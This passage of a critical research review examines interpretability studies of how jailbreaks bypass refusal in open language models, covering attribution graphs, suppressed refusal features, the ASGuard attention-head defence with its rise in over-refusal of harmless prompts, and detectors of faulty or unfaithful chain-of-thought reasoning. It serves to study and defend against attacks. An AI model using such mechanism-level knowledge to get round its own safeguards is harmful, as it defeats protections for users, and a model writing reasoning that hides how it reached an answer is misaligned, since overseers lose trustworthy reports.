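The main graphs stop 26 layers before the output. Wagle and colleagues tested whether this mattered by repeating the analysis on layers 0 to 15 with the same prompts, transcoders and settings. The correlation between rerouting and success fell from 0.461 to 0.213, a value compatible with chance. The correlations for graph deviation and emergent features changed sign.

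More worrying, an attack's rerouting score in the shallow graphs was almost uncorrelated with its score in the deeper ones (−0.059 across the 30 pairs). The correlation was 0.014 for emergent features and only 0.315 for graph deviation, the highest of the three. If path rerouting measured how an attack changes the model's computation in both versions, attacks that scored high in one should tend to score high in the other, so at least one version must be measuring mostly something else.

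Wagle and colleagues argue that the drop isn't evidence against the mechanism. They attribute it to poor transcoders at layer 3 and layers 5 to 10, where each transcoder explains less than 70% of the variance in the MLP's output. They say the original result holds because the first six layers form a "consistently high-fidelity" part of the graph.

The figures for those six layers don't support this:

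| Layer | Variance explained | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.5% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 100.0% | 179.4 |
| 2 | 82.5% | 8.5 |
| 3 | 21.2% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 89.5% | 5.4 |
| 5 | 44.0% | 3.5 |

The main graphs therefore also include two of the layers they blame. Because edges connect only consecutive layers, every path from layer 0 to layer 5 passes through layer 3, where the transcoder fails to explain almost four-fifths of the variance. If bad transcoders discredit the deeper result, they also cast doubt on the shallow one.

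Elsewhere in the paper, Wagle and colleagues write that the transcoders explain more than 98% of the variance at every layer, but their own figures show this for only 4 of the 32, and only one of those four is in the main graphs. They attribute the weak results to using the same sparsity penalty throughout, but they also describe setting the penalty to zero for layer 0 and layers 2 to 5. It is unclear from the published account which transcoders produced the main result.

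The transcoders may also be too small. Each has 4,096 features, while each MLP in the model has 11,008 neurons, according to Hugging Face's *Llama-2-7b-chat-hf / config.json*. That is too few features to represent each neuron separately, let alone separate the concepts that neurons mix. Draye and colleagues used 65,536 features per layer for a Llama model with about a seventh as many parameters.

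One of the paper's validation tests shows how much the transcoders leave out. On ten prompts, Wagle and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the predictions of the original model and those of its substitute. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical. It was 0.0014 with error nodes and 46.96 without them. The error nodes guarantee a match whether or not the mechanisms agree, so the improvement does not prove that the graph is faithful to the model, although Wagle and colleagues take it as proof. The second figure is more informative because it shows that the features alone barely reproduce the model's predictions. Since error nodes have no incoming edges, path rerouting misses whatever they carry.

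A second validation test compares transcoder attribution with a gradient-based method on ten pairs. Wagle and colleagues describe their estimates as 18 times more stable, which is the average deviation with gradients (3.995) divided by the average deviation with transcoders (0.217). The two averages are on different scales, so their ratio doesn't measure stability. The spread relative to the average was 34% for transcoders and 46% for gradients, a much smaller advantage.

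### Where refusal might happen

Even with perfect transcoders, the first six layers may be the wrong place to look. Li and colleagues placed Llama-2-7B-chat's "safety layers", the ones that matter most for telling harmful requests from harmless ones, at layers 6 to 14, which start just beyond the main graphs. The exact range is doubtful, because Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, couldn't reproduce the layer-level result on the same model.

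Wagle and colleagues' own data also suggest that later layers matter, which a graph ending at layer 5 would omit. They projected the model's activations onto two dimensions at layers 5, 10 and 15, using 150 prompts of each kind. Successful jailbreaks lay between harmful and harmless requests at layer 5, but among the harmful ones by layer 15. If the projection is accurate, the model comes to represent these jailbreaks much like openly harmful requests, yet still answers them. In one successful attack, the clearest difference in activations was a block of strongly active features at layer 10 that was almost absent from the clean prompt and from a failed attack.

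Wagle and colleagues drew edges only within a single token position, which is probably a bigger problem than their choice of layers. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) suggests what this restriction could hide. It compares activations on roleplay attacks with those on the same requests without the roleplay, and measures how closely the signal that separates harmful from harmless requests stays aligned between the two. When roleplay reversed a refusal, alignment stayed at 0.75–0.80 on the words of the request but was only 0.09–0.14 where the reply begins. When the model still refused, alignment where the reply begins was 0.26–0.30.

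The harm signal was thus largely intact in one place and weak in another. The roleplay study doesn't identify how the signal normally gets from the request to the reply, but only attention could carry it there. If the sliding attacks work in a similar way, the important change happens on edges that Wagle and colleagues didn't draw. The paths they did draw could still change as a side effect, which might be enough to produce a correlation.

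### Five hundred more pairs

A larger sample could have settled whether the correlation was real. Wagle and colleagues ran their pipeline on 500 more pairs in only 23 minutes, and 42 of the attacks succeeded, more than ten times as many as in the main experiment.

The clean and adversarial prompts in these pairs were about unrelated subjects, such as polar bears and hacking, so their graphs had almost nothing in common. Graph deviation was between 0.866 and 0.983 for every pair, too narrow a range to be useful. The number of emergent features ranged from 3 to 1,668. Path rerouting was zero for every pair, even for the 42 successes, because there were no shared paths to compare.

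This severely limits where the method applies, since someone who receives a suspicious prompt doesn't have a matching clean prompt. Wagle and colleagues suggest comparing each attack with a range of possible clean prompts instead. The 500 pairs neither support nor contradict the main result. A useful replication would need a few hundred sliding attacks, each paired with a clean prompt on its opening topic.

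### Removing the emergent features

Ablating the three most active emergent features did not restore refusal in any of the four successful attacks. Wagle and colleagues nonetheless write in the abstract that intervening on the patterns they identified makes the model more robust.

They think the explanation is redundancy, meaning that an attack spreads its effect over many features and others compensate when a few are missing. They mention preliminary evidence of this compensation but do not present it. They also estimate that the three features carried only 15% of the total activation of emergent features.

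This doesn't fit the gravity attack, which had only three emergent features. Removing the top three should have removed them all, but the attack still worked. Any redundancy there must be in features that the graph comparison missed. The 15% figure is also doubtful as a typical value. No pair in the main experiment had more than 20 emergent features, so the three most active must account for at least 15% in every pair, and for more in most.

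A simpler explanation, which Wagle and colleagues accept as possible, is that these features did not cause the attacks to succeed. Four attempts are also very few. A method that restored refusal half the time would still fail all four times in about 6% of such experiments. Wagle and colleagues left interventions on whole paths to future work, so path rerouting, the one measure that correlated with success, has not been tested causally.

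Larger interventions on the same model have had some effect. In *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) looked for the connections that lead Llama-2-7B-chat to start answering a jailbreak. Their attacks added a string of apparent gibberish to a harmful request. They searched about 1.6 million connections between attention heads and MLPs, including those that determine where attention goes, and removed the most important 5% while the model produced its first token. The intact model then wrote the rest of the response.

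The model refused 48% of the jailbreaks about hacking and stealing, and 80% of those in a broader set. Starting the reply with a random token instead led to refusal in 28% and 30% of cases, so part of the effect comes from just disturbing the first word. The damaged model also tended to produce the same repetitive opening whatever the prompt. Mehrbod and colleagues didn't check how the removal affected harmless requests. The attacks differ from the sliding ones, so the results can't be compared directly, but they do show that three features in the first six layers were a very small part of the model to target.

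## Interventions on the pathways that attacks change

Removing features that an attack had added didn't restore refusal in any of the four jailbreaks that Wagle and colleagues tested. But an attack can also work by suppressing features, and a standard attribution graph leaves out inactive features, including any that other features keep below their activation thresholds. About 99% of transcoder features are inactive on any given prompt, so there are many candidates to check.

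In October 2026, Swain and Dutta proposed a way to find the inactive features that matter and tested whether jailbreaks act on them. They studied five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Three were trained to follow instructions (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 3 4B) and two were base models, which only continue text (Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B).

### Scoring a feature that may be silent

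For each model, Swain and Dutta picked 50 features that were consistently more active on harmful requests the model refused than on harmless prompts. They set each feature to zero while the model responded to up to 100 of the refused requests, and a second language model judged whether the new responses were harmful. The share of refusals that turned into harmful answers measures how much refusal depends on that feature. The highest share was 82.5%, for a feature in Gemma 3.

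Between 78% and 100% of the candidates passed this test, depending on the model, but a candidate passed if removing it changed even one refusal. In a later control, disturbing random features changed 5% of refusals. At that rate, 100 trials would produce at least one change 99% of the time. Many features had much larger effects, and in Gemma 2 all 47 that passed changed at least a fifth of refusals. A separate search using a second set of harmful prompts found mostly the same features, including 33 of 39 in Gemma 3.

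The results for the base models are harder to trust, because a base model "refuses" mainly by going off topic. When asked for a discriminatory interview script, Gemma 2 produced an unrelated maths exercise, and with one feature removed, it produced a table of figures for the same exercise. Swain and Dutta include this among examples chosen to show the largest changes. Their examples from Qwen3-8B are more convincing, since the model first refuses clearly. But the altered answers read more like a continuation of the user's message than a reply to it, so removing the feature may have disrupted the model's behaviour as an assistant as well as its refusal.

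Swain and Dutta then combined three quantities into a score:

score = z(drive) × z(inhibition) × share of refusals lost

Drive and inhibition are the α and γ defined earlier, averaged over all refused prompts. The z means that each is measured in standard deviations above or below the average for the features that passed the first test. Swain and Dutta multiplied the terms so that a large one couldn't make up for a small one, and they describe the score as high only when drive, inhibition and the effect on refusal are all high.

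This isn't true of the formula they used. A below-average value has a negative z, and two negatives multiply to a positive. Suppose that removing any of these features loses 60% of refusals:

| Feature | z(drive) | z(inhibition) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +0.6 |
| B | −1 | −1 | +0.6 |
| C | +1 | −1 | −0.6 |

Feature B has weak drive and weak inhibition but ties with A, which is the kind of feature the score should find.

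The same thing happens often in the published results. Of the 30 top-ranked features in Gemma 3, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2, 17 have below-average drive and below-average inhibition. The second-ranked feature in Llama 3.2 has inhibition 2.6 standard deviations below average. Swain and Dutta mention in an appendix that the product is positive whether both values are above average or both are below, but they don't change the score. Rescaling drive and inhibition to run from 0 to 1 before multiplying them would fix the problem.

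Drive and inhibition seem to contain information that activations lack. Swain and Dutta trained simple classifiers to tell harmless prompts from refused ones, and measured them by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random refused prompt above a random harmless one. On Gemma 2, a classifier using the activations of the 50 candidates scored 0.657, and one using their drive and inhibition scored 0.788. The second classifier gave more weight to drive than to inhibition, so much of the gain may come simply from measuring how close a feature is to its threshold.

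### The same request, refused and answered

To see what real jailbreaks do to these features, Swain and Dutta used the matched pairs described earlier, in which an automated attack rewrites a refused request until the model complies. The rewritten version typically presents the request as fiction, technical documentation or education. They report ten features for each instruction-trained model:

| Model | Features with lower activation | Largest fall | Change in that feature's inhibition |
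|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8 of 10 | 80% | × 4.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 of 10 | 60% | × 3.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6 of 10 | 33% | × 2.3 |

Inhibition rose for 19 of the 20 features whose activation fell, but for only 2 of the 10 whose activation rose. For the three highest-scoring features listed for each model, inhibition rose by a factor of 1.7 to 4.0. Features with higher scores also lost more activation, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 in each model. This is good evidence that the score measures a real effect, despite the problem with its signs.

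It is less clear what the score measures. The list for Gemma 3 leaves out the model's four highest-scoring features, and the first feature on it has below-average drive and inhibition. The Gemma 3 results therefore can't show that jailbreaks target features with strong drive and inhibition. A feature that starts with little inhibition can also more easily show a large relative increase.

A bigger concern is that the activations and the inhibition are both averages over all of a prompt's tokens, and the rewritten prompts are often longer. As in the earlier example of the feature that looked 83% suppressed, added text can lower a feature's average even if the feature responds as before.

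Adding text to a prompt can raise average inhibition if the new text activates inhibitory features, though added length alone does not. Suppose a feature for fiction has a negative edge into the refusal feature. It has an activation of 1 on two of a request's 20 tokens and on 24 of the 60 tokens in the rewritten version, so its average rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and the measured inhibition quadruples. But if the fiction feature is active only on the story and the refusal feature only on the request, they may never interact. Swain and Dutta's formula multiplies average activations by fixed weights, so it doesn't account for whether the two features are active at the same token.

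The choice of prompts could also exaggerate the falls in activation. For each feature, Swain and Dutta started from the refused prompts on which it was most active. Almost any rewording of those prompts would tend to lower its activation because of regression to the mean.

Neither problem explains all the results, because ten of the 30 features became more active under attack. But the results for Gemma 2 suggest that the concern about prompt length is justified. Measured inhibition rose by a factor of 3.2 to 6.6 for all ten features tested, yet only three became less active. One feature's average activation stayed at 90.5 although its inhibition rose by a factor of 4.7. The activation of three others rose by 89% to 1,762%, which Swain and Dutta attribute to the longer and more elaborate prompts.

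Better comparisons would be easy to make. The automated attack succeeded in 182 of 503 attempts on Gemma 2, so there should be more than 300 failed attempts to compare with the successes. If inhibition rises just as much when the model still refuses, it probably doesn't cause the jailbreak. Measuring activations only on the tokens of the request would also remove most of the effect of length, although heavy rewording would make those tokens harder to identify.

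### Strengthening the inhibitors and undoing the attack

Swain and Dutta avoided the problem of changing text in their next experiment. They took prompts that the model refused, left the wording alone, and multiplied the activations of all the features that inhibit a chosen refusal feature:

| Change | Average change in the refusal feature | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
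| Inhibitors × 2 | −24% | 9% |
| Inhibitors × 4 | −35% | 18% |
| Inhibitors × 8 | −42% | 29% |
| Random features × 8 | −6% | 5% |

The effect grows steadily with the size of the change and is much larger than for random features from the same layers. This is the strongest causal evidence in the study. But the 29% figure comes from an eightfold increase, and real attacks on the instruction-trained models produced increases of at most about fourfold. Within that range, the intervention changed no more than 18% of refusals. A fourfold increase also lowered activation by only 35%, whereas the feature in Qwen3-1.7B whose inhibition quadrupled under attack lost 80% of its activation. These are different measurements and needn't match exactly, but the gap suggests that inhibition accounts for only part of the loss.

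Swain and Dutta conclude that suppressing a safety feature is sufficient to produce compliance. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the inhibitors also affect many other features, any of which might matter for refusal. One could check by strengthening the inhibitors while holding that feature at its original value. If the model still complied, the effect must have gone through something else.

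Reversing an attack was much harder. When Swain and Dutta reset a single feature to its activation on the refused prompt, Gemma 2 went back to refusing in 27 of 182 cases (15%). Weakening the feature's inhibitors raised its activation but also rarely restored refusal. They infer that refusal depends on several features together, so restoring one is usually not enough, even though losing one can stop the model from refusing.

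This is a poor test of that claim, though the claim may be right. The attack had lowered the activation of only three of the ten features. Three others had an average activation of zero on the refused prompt, one hadn't changed, and three had risen, so resetting those last three meant lowering them. The highest success rate, 30%, was for a feature that the attack had raised from 1.3 to 24.3. Resetting the three features that had fallen restored refusal in 10%, 20% and 25% of cases. Because the base model rarely refuses in plain words, some of these "restored" refusals may just result from disturbing the text.

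Two other studies better support the idea that refusal is spread over several features. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) looked for the smallest set of changes that would make a model refuse a successful jailbreak. They stretched or shortened the original request to match the jailbreak's length, then copied its value for one feature at one token into the jailbreak. After each change, they recalculated which change would next bring the model's first-word prediction closest to a refusal. On a Llama model, this took six changes on average. Earlier methods, which averaged over tokens and chose all the features at once, usually failed even after 20. A small combination of changes can therefore be enough to make the model refuse, but this doesn't show that the attack worked by altering those particular features.

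*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) suggests why a combination might be needed. Ablating 3,000 connections cut the refusal rate on 64 harmful requests from 93.8% to 20.3%. The study then restored one number at each prompt token, the residual stream's position along the refusal direction at layer 15, and recovered 94.2% of the lost refusal score. Many features can contribute to that number, so resetting a single feature would restore only part of it. The study used ablation rather than a jailbreak to weaken refusal, and it warns against concluding that all natural refusal is one-dimensional.

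Where researchers intervene may also matter. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* reports restoring refusal by reversing changes at the last few tokens before the reply, where the signal separating harmful from harmless requests had weakened. The reversal acted on whole residual-stream vectors, so it could correct many features at once.

### Why counting suppressed features found nothing

Wagle and colleagues reported that the number of suppressed features had almost no correlation with jailbreak success, and argued that successful attacks bypass safety features while leaving them active. Swain and Dutta reached a conflicting conclusion, that jailbreaks work partly by suppressing safety features, although the two sets of measurements are mostly compatible.

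Wagle and colleagues counted every feature that weakened in the first six of 32 layers, so they would have missed any feature near the output that helps produce a refusal. Swain and Dutta followed a few features that refusal depends on. Most were in the last fifth of the model, though some in Gemma 2 were as early as layer 9.

The clean prompts also differed. Wagle and colleagues used harmless requests, while Swain and Dutta used requests that the model refused, so only Swain and Dutta started from prompts on which refusal features were usually active.

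The count was also zero for 23 of the 30 pairs, so any correlation with success had to come from the other seven. One reason for the many zeros may be that a matched feature counted as suppressed only if it lost more than half of its activation. Under that rule, just three of the 30 features in Swain and Dutta's matched pairs would count, even though 20 of them weakened.

Swain and Dutta's results also suggest that a raw count would be a poor predictor even in the right layers. Refusal depends much more on some features than on others, and jailbreaks don't always suppress the most important ones. In Gemma 3, the feature whose removal changed 82.5% of refusals became 16% more active under attack.

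On balance, the evidence suggests that some jailbreaks suppress features that refusal depends on. It gives little indication of how often suppression is the main cause. Wagle and colleagues' data are not good evidence against this view. To settle the matter, researchers could take the gradual topic-changing attacks from their study, pair each with a direct version of the same harmful request, and track the late refusal features in the same Llama model. An attack could also weaken some refusal features while leaving others active but without effect.

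### Rescaling attention heads as a defence

Both studies based their measurements on transcoder features, which describe the MLP layers. If an attack works by changing where the model attends, those measurements would at best capture its consequences. In *ASGUARD*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) looked for the cause in the attention heads and used what they found to build a defence.

They studied an attack that puts a harmful request into the past tense, as if it were a question about history. They collected requests that the model refused in the present tense but answered in the past tense, along with requests that it refused in both. For each pair, they scored the connection from one component u to another component v:

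score(u→v) = (output of u on past-tense prompt − output of u on present-tense prompt) × average gradient at v

The gradient measures how much a small change in v's input would affect the model's output, averaged over 100 steps between the two runs. The calculation uses the original model, so it can account for changes in where a head attends, which standard attribution graphs hold fixed.

Park and colleagues then looked for heads that appeared only in the circuits of successful attacks, and found between 7 and 11 in each of four models. Using failed attacks as a comparison strengthens the design, because a head that merely responds to the past tense should appear in both kinds of circuit. All the MLP layers appeared in both, but each layer was a single node, so the comparison couldn't reveal differences between individual features.

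Setting the selected heads to zero lowered the attack's success rate by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 1 or 2 for random heads. The heads therefore contribute to the attack, but most of its success remains without them. On the Llama model, a simple classifier using the output of a single head distinguished past from present tense with at most 77% accuracy, and for some of the selected heads its accuracy was no better than chance. Only a few of the heads can therefore reasonably be called "tense detectors".

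The full defence, ASGuard, has two further steps. Park and colleagues learned a multiplier for each channel of each selected head, trained so that the model would refuse the past-tense requests. They then trained the whole model on refusals with these multipliers in place, and finally removed the multipliers. The idea is that the model has to learn a way of refusing that doesn't depend on the vulnerable heads. The results were:

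| Model | Attack success | Borderline harmless prompts refused | General knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% → 8% | 28.9% → 66.8% | 68.2 → 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51% → 8% | 12.9% → 70.5% | 74.2 → 74.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38% → 19% | 70.5% → 88.0% | 72.2 → 72.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 28% → 9% | 43.5% → 69.2% | 60.5 → 60.6 |

The attack became much less effective and general knowledge barely changed, but every model refused far more harmless prompts. These prompts are hard cases that sound harmful, so the rates would be lower in ordinary use. Even so, an increase from 12.9% to 70.5% is a major drawback for a defence that Park and colleagues describe as minimising over-refusal. They also appear to have trained and tested on rewordings of the same 100 requests, so the defence may work less well on new requests.

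Some of the improvement doesn't depend on finding the right heads. When Park and colleagues applied both steps to ten random heads in Llama, attack success fell to 5%, lower than with the selected heads. But the model also refused 89.0% of the borderline prompts, versus 66.8% with the selected heads, so the circuit comparison seems to help mainly by limiting these refusals.

Ordinary training on refusals shows a similar trade-off. With a small share of refusals in the training data, attack success was 21% and the model refused 50.8% of borderline prompts. With a larger share, the figures were 3% and 80.3%. A straight line between these results gives about 72% over-refusal at 8% attack success. ASGuard's 66.8% is only about five percentage points better.

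The Llama model trained against past-tense requests also resisted two attacks it hadn't seen. Success rates fell from 15% to 1% for strings of apparent gibberish, and from 30% to 15% for requests written as formal logic. This is more likely because the model refuses readily in general, including two-thirds of borderline harmless prompts, than because the selected heads play a role in several kinds of attack. When Park and colleagues searched for the heads involved in the two unseen attacks, they found only one that was also on the list for past-tense requests.

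## Classifiers trained to recognise faulty computation from graph structure

Every comparison so far has needed a matching clean prompt, which is rarely available in practice. An alternative is to turn each graph into a fixed list of numbers, such as its node count and average edge weight, and train a classifier on many graphs with known outcomes. The classifier can then score a new graph without a clean graph for comparison. Wagle and colleagues treated path rerouting as a predictor of jailbreak success, but calculating it requires two graphs.

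Researchers have mostly used such classifiers to find ordinary mistakes in language models. The results are only indirect evidence about attacks, but they help show whether the overall shape of a graph indicates faulty computation.

### Reasoning errors in a Llama model

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, looked for faulty steps in the written reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They gave it arithmetic expressions, Boolean expressions (combinations of "true" and "false") and school word problems, then labelled each step of its answers correct or incorrect. They discarded everything after the first error, because a later step can apply valid arithmetic to a wrong number.

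The arithmetic and Boolean datasets include only steps on which a larger Llama model and a checking program agreed. The larger model alone labelled the word problems. It agreed with human annotators 84% of the time on a sample of arithmetic and Boolean problems, so the word-problem labels probably contain a fair number of mistakes.

They trained a transcoder with 131,072 features for each layer, built a graph for each step with the circuit-tracer library, and pruned it to the nodes and edges that carried about 80% of the influence. They then calculated three groups of measures:

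- Global measures include the number of active features, the probability of the likeliest next token and how uncertain the model was about that token.
- Node measures include the average and maximum activation, the influence of the error nodes and the number of active features in each layer.
- Topological measures describe the connections. They include the number and weight of the edges, how far influence runs through a few hubs, and the length of the shortest path from the prompt to the output.

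The classifier used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, each fitted to the mistakes of the trees before it. The baselines used the model's confidence or its activations. AUROC for finding the incorrect steps was:

| Problems | Steps | Incorrect | Graph classifier | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 155,434 | 1.2% | 0.925 | 0.765 |
| Boolean | 126,624 | 0.2% | 0.759 | 0.588 |
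| Word problems | 8,737 | 6.6% | 0.702 | 0.626 |

The choice of classifier wasn't crucial. Simple logistic regression on the same measures scored 0.895, 0.764 and 0.738.

The arithmetic result is impressive, but the classifier would be hard to use because catching 95% of the incorrect steps would also mean flagging 37% of the correct ones. Since errors are rare, that means about 32 false alarms for every error found. The Boolean result is less certain than the size of the dataset suggests, because the test set contained only a fifth of the steps, and only about 50 of those were incorrect.

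There is also some doubt about what the graphs describe. Zhao and colleagues traced each graph from the last token of the step, so it shows how the model chose the next token, which may be just a line break, and not how it produced the wrong number. When they traced from the end of the previous step instead, before the model had started on the faulty one, AUROC fell to 0.860 on arithmetic and 0.687 on Boolean problems but was essentially unchanged on word problems, at 0.703. Much of the signal is therefore present before the model makes the error.

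The classifier may succeed because the graph reflects how hard the next step is. It still outperformed the baselines among arithmetic problems with the same number of operators, so it isn't just detecting long expressions. But steps within a problem also differ in difficulty. The word-problem data include introductory phrases, which count as correct, and a classifier could score much better just by distinguishing these from calculations. Comparing correct and incorrect steps that perform the same operation would be a stricter test.

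### A classifier for each kind of problem

If faulty computation had a characteristic shape, a classifier trained on one kind of problem should work on another. For the most part, it didn't:

| Trained on | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on Boolean | Tested on word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.925 | 0.616 | 0.570 |
| Boolean | 0.696 | 0.759 | 0.444 |
| Word problems | 0.551 | 0.458 | 0.702 |
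| All three | 0.905 | 0.652 | 0.706 |
| Best baseline | 0.765 | 0.588 | 0.626 |

Only one of the six transfers beat the best baseline, and two did worse than chance. Training on all three kinds together recovered most of the performance, except on Boolean problems.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to detect new attacks. A developer can train a classifier on graphs of all known jailbreaks, but a new type of attack would still be unfamiliar to it, like the word problems in the first row. Arithmetic and school word problems seem at least as closely related as roleplay jailbreaks and prompt injections.

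### Two errors corrected by changing one feature

Zhao and colleagues also used the classifier to choose interventions. When asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied the result by 7 too early. The classifier flagged this step, and its most important measures indicated an unusually high activation late in the model. The researchers traced this to a feature in the last layer associated with multiplication. When they set this feature to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the right answer, 147.

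In the other case, the model correctly computed the sum inside −(5 + 4 × 9) as 41, but then subtracted 41 from −1 and answered −42. Amplifying a multiplication feature made it multiply 41 by −1 instead.

These are two hand-picked cases without a success rate, so they show only that changing a single feature can sometimes correct an error. The first is also weak evidence about the cause of the error, because a feature in the last layer acts almost directly on the output. Setting it to zero has much the same effect as discouraging the model from writing "Multiply", which would fix the answer whatever had caused the mistake. In both cases, the clue was the strength of a particular feature rather than the way the graph was connected.

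### Adversarial images and malware

The errors in that study arose naturally. *NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested a graph classifier on real attacks, but the attacks were against small image and malware classifiers. The image model sorts small photographs into ten classes with about 95% accuracy. The two malware models decide whether a program is malicious, one from features of its file and the other from records of its behaviour.

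Their graphs are simpler than attribution graphs. Each node is a neuron, or a channel of an image-processing layer, whose activation exceeds a threshold. Each edge carries the model's learned weight for that connection. A graph neural network, which repeatedly updates each node's description using its neighbours, then classifies the graph as clean or adversarial.

The image experiments used three white-box attacks, which require access to the model's weights, and three black-box attacks, which don't. The malware experiments used one attack on each model. Classifiers trained and tested on the same image attack were between 96.8% and 99.0% accurate. On malware, accuracy was 100%.

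A stricter test trained the detector on white-box attacks and tested it on black-box ones, or the reverse. Accuracy stayed between 96.7% and 100%, far better transfer than Zhao and colleagues found between kinds of reasoning problem. However, the published percentages are consistent with test sets of only 30 adversarial and 30 clean images. Even a perfect 30 out of 30 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true detection rate of 88%. The attacks could also change each pixel by up to 30% of its range, or about 76 of 255 brightness levels, which a person would easily notice. The detector may therefore have learned to recognise the heavy noise that all six attacks had in common.

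The only method compared with NeuroTrace was CIGA, an earlier graph-based detector. CIGA caught between 90.0% and 99.5% of the attacks, and NeuroTrace caught between 98.3% and 99.8%. The comparison is uneven because NeuroTrace trains on adversarial examples, while CIGA trains only on clean inputs.

The design also can't show that connections matter. The learned weights are the same for every input, so two graphs from the same model can differ only in their activations and in which nodes pass the threshold. Arranging the activations as a graph may make them easier to learn from, but it adds no information about the input. The threshold seems to have made little difference to the graphs' shape. The average graph had 2,330 nodes for each of the three image attacks with reported graph sizes, and the average number of edges varied by less than 0.2%. A classifier given the same activations without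 the graph might do just as well, and Ben Hmida and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet tested detectors that don't use graphs.

### Graphs compared with written reasoning

A classifier can also compare a graph with what the model wrote. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried to detect written reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. For example, a model might choose an answer first and then write steps that justify it. They used existing human-labelled answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to questions about logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biomedicine.

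The method works sentence by sentence:

1. Choose a few tokens, favouring those where the model was uncertain and where a different word would have changed what followed.
2. Trace a small attribution graph from the last of these tokens, keeping only features at the chosen positions, and compress it into a vector with a graph neural network.
3. Make another vector for the same sentence by averaging the model's activations at layer 15.
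4. Link the graph-based vectors of all the sentences into one network and the activation-based vectors into another, then measure the distance between the two networks. A large distance counts as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

The accuracy was:

| Questions | Shen and colleagues | Language model judging the text | Graph measures of Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 69.0% | 52.9% | Out of memory |
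| Misconceptions | 78.0% | 61.1% | 68.0% |
| Algebra | 77.0% | 73.7% | 63.0% |
| Biomedicine | 78.0% | 70.2% | Out of memory |

The lead over the text-only judge in F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms, was only 1.4 to 4.2 points on the first three sets but 10.5 on biomedicine. The methods may not all have been tested on the same questions. On misconceptions, a test set of 90 answers could produce the accuracies of all ten methods that don't use circuits, but not several of the circuit-based results.

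The distance is better understood as the output of a trained classifier than as an independent measurement of a mismatch, because training adjusts the vectors so that the distance is small for answers labelled faithful and large for the others. Shen and colleagues interpret it as a mismatch between the model's internal computation and its displayed reasoning, but the vectors for the displayed reasoning are themselves internal activations. The method therefore compares two descriptions of the model's internals, and the displayed text affects the distance only through its effect on those internals.

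Transfer again depended on the subject. A detector trained on misconceptions kept 91% of the usual F1 score on logic questions, and one trained on biomedicine kept 83% on misconceptions. In most transfers to or from algebra, detectors kept less than half.

### Graph shape or activation strength

Attribution graphs take a lot of compute to produce, so it matters whether their connections help classifiers more than a list of activations would. In the arithmetic experiment, removing the topological measures lowered AUROC by only 0.016, compared with 0.029 for the global measures and 0.042 for the node measures, which include activation strength. The groups overlap, so the topological measures could be informative without adding much to the other two. Still, these results suggest that a graph's connections contribute little beyond simpler summaries.

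Zhao and colleagues' stronger-looking argument for graphs is that probes trained on the model's activations scored only 0.53 to 0.56, but those scores are suspiciously low. On Boolean and word problems, the probes did best at layer 0, the token embeddings, where the model hasn't yet computed anything. A step's average activation should at least distinguish a hard multiplication from an introductory phrase, and this alone ought to help predict errors. The probes may have failed to learn because there were so few errors.

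Probes have done much better on a related task. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) trained them to detect false answers from three models, including Llama 3.1 8B. In all 12 combinations of model and question set, the best probe's AUROC was at least 0.367 higher than that of the best method based on sampling several answers. In the Llama model, the signal on one question set peaked near layer 14.

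The fairest comparison comes from *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025), which didn't use graphs. The researchers trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained certain names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained others. They then built detectors from normal examples alone and measured how well these identified the faulty ones. Some detectors used activations, and others used attribution, which here means the estimated effect of each attention head on the answer.

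With the better of two scoring methods, detectors using activations and attribution scored almost the same on Mistral 7B (0.846 and 0.850), while activations did better on Llama 3.1 8B (0.762 against 0.730). Attribution sometimes did slightly better than chance where activations failed, so it isn't entirely redundant, but simply combining the two didn't improve the results. These detectors used the effects of single components and not the connections between them, so the results are stronger evidence against using attribution scores than against using graph shape.

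*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing graph shape. The researchers traced Llama 3 8B as it answered questions from retrieved documents, then trained a classifier on node types, the pattern of connections and edge weights, without activations as separate inputs. The classifier was on average 11.5% more accurate at recognising correct answers than the model was when asked whether its own answer was right. That baseline is weak, and a probe would have been better. The edge weights also still reflected activation strength.

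In those graphs, wrong answers tended to have shorter paths and more influence concentrated in a few nodes. But Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, found more concentration in layers where probes work well, so it isn't a general sign of failure. They built graphs that explain a probe's score instead of an output token, and used 35 structural measures to predict the probe's accuracy at each layer. Predicted and actual accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.91. This is good evidence that graph structure is related to what can be read from activations. However, they predicted accuracy for layers, not individual prompts, and the 35 measures include activation strength.

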